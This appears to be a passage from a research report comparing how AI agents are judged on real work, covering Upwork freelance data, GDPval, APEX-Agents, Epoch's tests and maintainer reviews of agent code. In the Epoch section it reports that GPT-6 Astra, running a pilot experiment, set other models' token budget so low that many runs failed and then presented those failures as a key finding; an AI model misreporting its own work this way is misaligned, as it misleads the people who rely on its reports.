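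Upwork shows some signs of this. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of data from freelance platforms, reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell 13%. More competition or a shift toward smaller jobs could explain the fall.

### Agents with feedback from an expert

In November 2025, Upwork announced that projects were up to 70% more likely to be completed when people and agents worked together than when agents worked alone (Upwork, 2025). The figure came from more than 300 real client projects, chosen because they were simple enough for agents to have a reasonable chance of completing them. Such jobs made up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform.

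The claim probably comes from a study by Upwork staff published the same month. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple Upwork jobs, and the largest gain was 71%. Clients had paid for all the jobs, each of which had a fixed price and a single deliverable. The jobs covered eight fields, including software, engineering, writing, translation and administrative support.

Experienced Upwork freelancers turned each job post into a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria that an evaluator could check quickly. An agent completed a job only if its work met every criterion marked critical or important. If it failed, the evaluator wrote feedback on each criterion and the agent tried again. The human contribution was this feedback, and the experts did none of the job themselves.

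| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Relative gain | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 71% | 19% |

GPT-5's 71% gain is relative to a low starting point. It completed about 20 of every 100 jobs alone and 14 more after feedback, leaving about 66 unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest relative gain but completed more jobs alone than GPT-5 did with an expert's help, so a client using GPT-5 would have had more jobs completed by switching models than by hiring the expert.

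Agents would probably have made some of this gain without expert advice, because their results vary between attempts and a second try can succeed by luck. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give agents a second attempt without feedback, which would have separated the effect of the advice from that of retrying. If seven of GPT-5's 14 extra jobs would have passed on a plain retry, the advice would account for only the other seven. But even a plain retry depends on someone noticing that the first attempt failed, and noticing this may be a large part of what the expert contributes.

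Grading errors could also inflate the gain. Agents retried only failed jobs, so a second evaluation could correct a wrong fail but not a wrong pass. The study did not measure how often evaluators agreed with each other.

Other features of the test make it hard to say how the agents would do in practice. According to the paper's pseudocode, agents received the rubric along with the job, which probably made the test easier, since a freelancer must work out what the client will check. But the agents had a very basic scaffold with no web access, which made it harder. With better tools, they might have completed more jobs alone and left fewer that needed the expert's help.

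### When is the feedback worth its cost?

Yi and colleagues also compare the expected value of using an agent alone, an agent with feedback or a human expert. If a job is worth *V* to the client when it succeeds, a method with success rate *s* and cost *c* has an expected value of *sV* − *c*. The more expensive of two methods is worth using when

$$V > \frac{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

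At GPT-5's success rates, if the agent costs almost nothing, feedback costs $10, and a human expert costs $60 and succeeds 95% of the time, the best option depends on the value of the job. Feedback raises the agent's success rate by 13.9 percentage points, so it is worth buying for jobs worth more than $10 ÷ 0.139, or about $72. The expert costs $50 more than the agent with feedback and has a success rate 61.5 points higher, so hiring the expert for the whole job is better above $50 ÷ 0.615, or about $81. An agent with feedback is therefore the best option only for jobs worth between about $72 and $81.

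Cheaper feedback or a more expensive expert would widen that range. Yi and colleagues describe their cost analysis as illustrative. The formula also assumes that a client loses only the price when a job fails. But a client who uses an agent alone must check the work or risk using something faulty, so the cheapest option is less attractive than it looks.

Upwork has a commercial interest in this question because its business depends on clients continuing to pay freelancers. In its remarks on its third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) also announced a public beta of Upwork Now, a service that connects clients and AI agents with human experts who can start immediately. A finding that agents struggle alone and do much better with an expert is good advertising for that service. The paper is more careful than the advertising, since it gives the starting rates and discusses the missing control.

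### How demand on Upwork has changed

Studies of the market itself look at the jobs clients post and how much they pay. One of the earliest, *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job postings from a leading freelance platform into 116 skill groups. After ChatGPT's launch, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the expected trend. Demand grew for skills ChatGPT complemented or did not affect.

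More recent figures show a broader decline. According to Huxiu, the data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less.

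*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by OpenAI and Upwork on 10 November 2026, reports that demand for freelance services has shifted as AI use has grown, with clients now requesting AI for a wider range of jobs and combining tasks in new ways. It also finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work.

The larger budgets mostly seem to reflect bigger jobs. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the study's figures for postings up to April 2026, adjusted for the type of work and the month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, these differences would raise total pay by about 43%, not far from the 52% difference in fixed-price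 budgets. The comparison is rough because the hours and prices come from different samples of contracts.

These are associations, so they do not show that adding AI to a job makes clients pay more. Clients who ask for AI may have more ambitious plans to begin with. Both sponsors also benefit from the idea that AI creates larger projects for people. Upwork has an app in ChatGPT, and the two companies have partnered to train and certify freelancers in AI skills.

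### Why demand does not measure what agents can do

Market data can show effects that a fixed set of projects cannot, such as some clients no longer hiring, falling prices and kinds of work that did not exist when researchers built the benchmark. It also includes the long, hourly and collaborative jobs that benchmarks usually leave out. But a fall in postings does not show that an agent could have done the jobs that are no longer posted.

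Many clients use AI to do the work themselves. Someone who needs a letter translated can paste it into ChatGPT, correct a few sentences and accept a less polished result than a professional's. This doesn't require an agent, and demand for translation began falling when ChatGPT was only a chatbot. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, completed 68% of the software jobs but only 17% of the 12 translation jobs. With so few jobs, the translation rate is very uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that demand fell because agents could meet a professional standard.

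AI can also reduce postings without doing any of the work. Upwork told investors that people are turning from traditional search to AI assistants, which has forced it to change how it finds customers. Clients who never reach the site post no jobs there, even if they hire a person elsewhere. A weak economy or a change in the company's strategy could also reduce postings, and Upwork says it now favors quality over quantity among its smaller clients.

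Rising average contract values are just as hard to interpret, because the average also rises when small contracts disappear. Upwork reported that the value of work per contract grew 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A platform with eight contracts of $200 and two of $2,000 has an average of $560. If half of the small ones disappear, the average rises to $800, although no one is paying more for anything and total spending has fallen by 14%. Upwork's contracts of $100,000 or more did increase by 7%, so there was some real growth among the largest contracts.

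The same loss of easy jobs can distort a benchmark that keeps adding new jobs from the market, as Yi and colleagues intend to do with UpBench. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and an agent can complete 20 of them. If clients stop posting ten of those 20 because they now use AI to do them, the agent can complete only ten of the remaining 90. Its score falls from 20% to 11%, although its ability hasn't changed.

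## Professional tasks graded by experts and employers

Employees do most professional work, so it never appears on freelance sites. Three other tests therefore use office tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. In APEX-Agents, from the AI data company Mercor, agents work in simulated offices and an AI grades their work against a rubric. In the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and judges the results by the standard it sets for employees.

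By February 2026, the best model had matched or beaten professionals in 74% of GDPval comparisons, but in November much newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard. Some of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks, and some from how each test converts judgments into a percentage.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, chosen because they had high total wages and at least 60% of their work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on work from their own careers. OpenAI has published 220 of these tasks and reports its results on them.

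Each task includes a written request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. OpenAI says the tasks take seven hours on average, although half of the published tasks take five hours or less.

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the full text of one task. The agent acts as the audio technician for a touring band and must draw a one-page stage plan showing where every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request specifies what each musician wants to hear, and even that the drummer's speaker should stand at about the 10 o'clock position. A real technician would probably have to ask the band for much of this information.

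An expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabeled submissions, one of which is the professional's. This takes over an hour on average. Each model attempts every task three times, and three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the verdict on any one task is fairly uncertain, but averaging over many comparisons removes much of that noise.

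### GDPval scores since launch

When the test launched in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5's win rate was about 39%, so the test did not obviously favor the products of its sponsor, OpenAI. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly.

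Some of GPT-5's losses were easy to prevent. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already see such faults, but it had inspected its work this way in only 15% of runs before the instruction, compared with 97% after.

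GDPval scores then rose quickly. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 Pro's result as 60% wins and 14% ties. The combined 74% was the top score in February 2026. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a much newer model, do not include GDPval.

Artificial Analysis still runs the published tasks on new models, but it compares the models only with each other. Its Elo scale gives one DeepSeek model 1,600 points and has no score for a human professional, so it can't be used to measure how much the 74% has changed. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,830. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, which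 includes animation and 3D design, so skill with office documents evidently doesn't guarantee equal skill in those fields.

A newer model can also score lower than its predecessor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of this ranking. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each task.

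### What a win is worth to an employer

GDPval measures the quality of a delivery, but an employer also has to pay someone to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time saved if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

*M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the professional needs alone. On the published tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checks the work. With checking and a win rate of 39%, the total is

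$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

The professional saves about 11% of the time the task would otherwise take. By the same formula, a model needs a win rate of at least 28% to save any time, and GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work slower. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% and everything else unchanged, the task would take about 219 minutes, a saving of 46%.

These figures are rough. A professional would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, which would make the model more useful than the formula implies. The formula also counts every loss as worthless, which other data in the paper contradict. On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of serious errors that the reviewer misses.

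Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, almost half, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

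GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its deliveries were unfit for use. If the deliveries that won were also usable, an employer who wanted only adequate work could have accepted around 82% of its deliveries, more than twice its win rate.

### APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person about two hours on average. The agent works in a simulated workplace with applications and a file system. Besides the files the agent needs, the file system contains duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients, whereas in GDPval the agent receives only the files it needs.

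In one task, a company has suffered a data breach, and the agent must decide whether the exposed information counts as personal data under European law. The files include details of the breach and articles on the relevant regulation, along with privacy laws from outside the European Union and material on an unrelated client. The agent has no web access and must find what it needs in the files.

An AI then checks the answer against a rubric of specific facts. About 90% of tasks end in a text answer, so this is less risky than having an AI judge a video or a 3D model. Brand and Burnham are also concerned that the tasks may be unlike ordinary office work, because the benchmark's developers used language models to help make them harder. Their other concern is that the scaffold gives agents 79 tools to manage, many of them thin wrappers around well-known Python tools that a model could probably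 use better directly.

Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 passed 43.3% of attempts after Anthropic restored access to it in the summer. It also reports that the model solved 243 of the 480 tasks (51%). The larger figure presumably counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so an employer who runs each task once should expect the lower rate.

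### Epoch tries to automate its own work

In Epoch AI's first attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks, mostly from Ho's own work. All of the agents failed.

Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. After about 40 comments, an article written by Claude Opus 4.5 still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter service Substack, which takes Ho about two hours of mostly tedious clicking. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. Ho notes that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on seeing and using a screen.

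Ho gave each task a 5% to 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and estimated that the chance would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the setup of the larger test, which came in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

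Epoch graded the work by the criteria it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that a model may earn most of its marks on the easier criteria. For example, it might suggest promising research directions but fail to turn them into an experiment that someone could run.

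GPT-6 Astra made its most revealing mistake while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion. To correct it, someone would have to notice the problem and rerun the experiment, not just edit the text.

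In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put too much information into its chart. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depended on judgment or on picking up a pattern from examples. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

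Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Retiring the task makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but it also lowers the success rate. If the chart task had stayed in, Fable 5.1 might have completed one task in 12 instead of none in 11. If Epoch keeps retiring tasks as models master them, models could fail all the remaining ones for years while AI takes over more of the work.

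In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee. The result is consistent with Ho's forecasts, although the tasks were different. It doesn't show how much closer the new models came to the standard, because a single serious fault is enough to fail a delivery, however many others it has.

These failures are limited evidence. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and Epoch set the standard itself. Hong and colleagues also group work that a manager would send back for revision with work that a manager would reject, though people's first drafts often need revision too. Ho mentions usually getting a lot of helpful comments on a draft.

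The rule against human help may also have held some models back. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the result, but in this test it had nobody to ask. A question about the token budget might have prevented the 22% of runs that were empty, but only if the model had suspected a problem. Its report suggests it did not.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

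An average score of 65% can describe very different sets of work. Suppose two agents each write ten reports for a client who needs every report to meet 20 criteria. Agent A meets 13 criteria in every report, while Agent B meets all 20 in five reports and only six in each of the other five. Experts also compare each report with a professional's and prefer whichever meets more criteria.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
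|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 65% | 65% |
| Reports the client accepts | 0% | 50% |
| Wins or ties against a careful professional (20 criteria met) | 0% | 50% |
| Wins or ties against a hurried professional (12 criteria met) | 100% | 50% |

Agent A never produces a report the client can use, but its reports are always better than the hurried professional's. Agent B is much more useful to this client, provided someone can tell its good reports from its bad ones. The rubric average does not reflect this difference at all. If a report must meet every criterion to be accepted, an average of 65% is compatible with any acceptance rate from zero to 65%.

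The leading agents in Epoch's evaluation resembled agent A, because they met 65% of the criteria without completing any of the 11 tasks. Fable 5 was closer to agent B on APEX-Agents, where Mercor reports that it met 59.2% of the criteria on average and passed 43.3% of attempts. If a pass requires meeting every criterion, the successful attempts contribute 43.3 points to that average. The other 56.7% of attempts contribute the remaining 15.9 points, so they met only about 28% of their criteria on average. Fable 5 therefore tended either to complete a task or to miss most of its criteria.

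Like the Remote Labor Index, GDP.pdf uses all-or-nothing grading, which can give mostly correct work a low score. In this test by the data company Surge AI, models answer questions about long professional documents. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion, so it can fail for missing a single footnote. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%.

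A pairwise result also depends on the opponent. GPT-5 could produce work that an employer would happily use and still lose to an excellent professional, as it often did on GDPval, or beat a poor professional despite producing work that nobody should use. The table compares the four tests.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 | 11 |
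| Origin | Written by professionals from their own work | Written by professionals, then made harder | Finished freelance projects | Epoch's regular work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours | Not given |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs | About what a new hire gets |
| Judge | Experts | AI | People | Epoch |
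| Main score | Wins and ties | Attempts passed | Projects as good as the professional's | Share of criteria met |

GDPval's rate of wins and ties is the measure most comparable to the automation rate, because both compare an AI's work with a professional's. But GDPval's experts only say which work they prefer, not whether a client would accept it.

This difference in grading is too small to explain the gap in February 2026, when the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the index. The tasks differ far more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets, while the index includes a lot of video, animation and 3D design, and its projects take four times as long. Win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer on GDPval but not on the index, so the kind of work probably explains more of the gap than length does.

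### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch in February 2026. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but argued that even very high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs. In these benchmarks, the agent receives one fixed request and delivers its work once. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants, respond to feedback, or fit the work to a company's policies and plans. The task writers also removed confidential and personal information, which may make the material simpler than the original.

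They considered GDPval the least realistic of the three because it supplies everything the task requires, with no need to search a cluttered workplace for it. The index does the same, but that is realistic for freelance work, where a client normally sends a brief and a few files.

More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still in the future. If a model can look up what happened, the task is easier for it than it was for the professional.

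The best direct evidence for their argument comes from GDPval itself. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to infer the missing context. The tasks were the same, so the shorter requests probably caused the drop. This is a measured example of the realism gap, although GPT-5 is now an old model and newer ones may cope better with vague instructions.

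Epoch's later tests support the same conclusion. Models released months after GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% result still could not do a new employee's work to Epoch's standard. But the specific failures only partly fit the explanation. GPT-6 Astra failed to recognize that a model with too few tokens can't answer, which required no knowledge of Epoch's policies. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of the house style. Both had the relevant information but judged it badly, so a longer brief would help only if it spelled out what a competent employee already knows.

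The results on APEX-Agents also suggest that an untidy workplace is not the main obstacle. Fable 5 passed 43.3% of attempts on APEX-Agents, where it worked among irrelevant files and unfinished projects, but completed only 15.8% of the much tidier freelance projects on the index. The APEX-Agents tasks are shorter and mostly need text answers, which probably made them easier despite the clutter. The clutter is artificial, however, and Brand and Burnham could not say how closely it resembles a real office.

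Their forecast about how work would change has held up better than a simple reading of the benchmark scores. They expected people to hand individual tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. Epoch now hands over its basic charts this way. Ho adds that an employee who hands over one task usually moves on to another that AI does less well, so a model could do all three February tasks well without replacing the person who used to do them.

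Epoch could test the argument more directly by giving each model the same 11 tasks twice, once with the information a new hire would get and once with a complete written brief. If the complete brief made most of the submitted work acceptable, missing context would be the main problem. If models still misread their own experiments, the problem would be their judgment, and adding context to a benchmark would do little to bring its scores closer to working practice.

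## Agent code that passes tests but fails human review

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index use different tasks and graders, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of grading. With software, researchers can grade the same code twice, first with automatic tests and then by asking whether a project would accept it. METR did this in 2025 and 2026, and both times found that the tests passed a lot of code that reviewers would send back. Newer benchmarks show a similar gap for much stronger models, though AI judges do much of the reviewing.

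### Eighteen tasks from the developer trial

METR (2025) took 18 tasks from its first developer trial, 15 from stdlib-js, a very large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold attempted the tasks without help. METR then ran the agent's code against tests that the developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. METR excluded a few runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

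The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff read one randomly chosen pull request for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
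| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

A linter is a program that checks code against style rules and looks for common mistakes. Defects outside the main function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed.

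One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's version passed all 26 of the human developer's tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the developer's version. But the agent's code was longer, had redundant type checks and did not use an existing library function that did part of the job. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

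The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 pull requests and 26 minutes across the four that passed the tests. If these estimates are right, a developer could have saved time by repairing the agent's drafts, since 42 minutes is well under 1.3 hours. But METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff could refer to the finished human version when making them, whereas a developer would first have to find out what was wrong.

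Zero acceptances out of four is also weaker evidence than it seems. If these projects would accept half of all code that passes the tests, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. METR needed a larger sample and reviewers from the projects themselves.

### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

The second study used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on GitHub, called issues. The agent gets an issue and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs tests from the pull request that originally solved the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. People checked these issues to remove tests that would reject valid solutions.

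METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written for 95 issues by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI, though they could sometimes have guessed.

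METR asked the reviewers to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favored the agents, since missing tests were the only defect that all four passing pull requests shared in the earlier study.

Maintainers also reject human work, so METR mixed in 47 patches by people that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports every acceptance rate as a share of the human one:

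$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share the maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

Judging from the number of patches per model, the agents passed the tests on about 56% of issues. The unadjusted gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points, so maintainers would have accepted a solution to about 21% of issues. The adjustment divides this by 0.68, which raises it to about 31%. That leaves a gap of about 25 points, close to the 24.2 that METR calculated from the exact data. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

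The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's intervals don't account for this. The data are consistent with a true rate of about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size depends on who reviews the code. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was strict.

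METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

The difference looks larger when measured as a time horizon. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when tests judged its code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures rely on extrapolation because most SWE-bench issues take people similar amounts of time.

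### Did newer models write more acceptable code?

The reasons for rejection changed between model generations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the issue. They accepted only slightly more patches from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, whereas 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

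Adjusted acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. *Are LLMs not getting better?* makes the same argument, and a reply to it points out that the five models were not always their developers' flagships. Five data points are too few to distinguish a flat trend from a gentle rise, and later models have done much better.

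The best evidence on later models is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a set of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. It also grades each patch twice. The basic solve rate is the share of all patches that pass every behavioral test. The "tasteful" rate is the share of all patches that pass those tests and also pass checks on unnecessary code, fit with the project's conventions, and quality compared with an expert's solution. The last column below shows the tasteful rate divided by the basic solve rate.

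| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of passing work that is also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

Code quality has clearly improved. About 40% of the working code from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 was also well written, compared with more than 60% from the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The gap between the share of code that works and the share that is also well written has narrowed less in percentage points, from 24 with GPT-5.4 to 23 with GPT-6 Astra, and from 29 with Opus 4.7 to 23 with Opus 5.5.

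Two AI models judge the quality here, using thresholds that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers. Automatic judges scored newer agents too high on the Remote Labor Index, and if these judges do the same, the real gap is larger.

The exact percentages also depend on how the benchmark is run. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported early July results in which GPT-5.5 had a tasteful rate of 15.9%. Three weeks later, its rate was 29.5%. By then, an update described in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) had added attempts, changed the set of scored tasks and replaced the single judge with two. The new judges gave scores about 4% lower on average, so they can't explain the rise. Small differences between models therefore mean little, although passing work fell well short of acceptable work under both versions.

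Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, relies more on human judgment in its FrontierCode benchmark. Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, on which Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from code that works but falls short on quality.

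*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such code. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

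### One attempt and no feedback

METR's agents had to get everything right the first time, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR says its results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

Results on Senior SWE-Bench support that caution. In July, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced tasteful solutions to 33 of 95 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks. There were 55 tasks on which at least one model succeeded. Many failures were therefore on tasks that a similar model could do, and another attempt or a reviewer's comment might have been enough to fix them.

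Projects do accept a lot of agents' work in practice. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the pull requests in which agents had reorganized existing code. People may have chosen suitable tasks and asked for corrections along the way, which would raise the rate. The developers may also have applied lower standards than METR's maintainers did, since many merged changes introduced problems that a linter could detect.

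Agent code can also be rejected for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving agents and found that common problems among the unmerged ones included not only failing tests and incomplete work, but also timing and the project's workflow.

### How reliable is human review?

METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged. Most of these rejections seem to have been over details, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR applied this looser standard to the agents' patches, their scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about details does not explain the gap.

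Reviewers also accept code that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make a program faster. Only 18 succeeded, and nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so they could not show that the patch had done anything.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change made about 70% of the fixes. A reviewer's approval is a better sign that code is useful than passing tests, but it is still a prediction of how useful the code will be.

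### Standards that the task never stated

An agent may fail a review because of a rule that nobody told it about. In one of METR's 2025 tasks, the agent wrote a function that returned the list it had processed, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify whether to return the list, and the tests did not check.

Tests can contain unstated requirements too. OpenAI argues that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers write them to check one particular solution. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) looked at 55 plausible patches labeled as wrong, 52 of which failed an additional test. The issue clearly required the tested behavior in only six cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in the rest.

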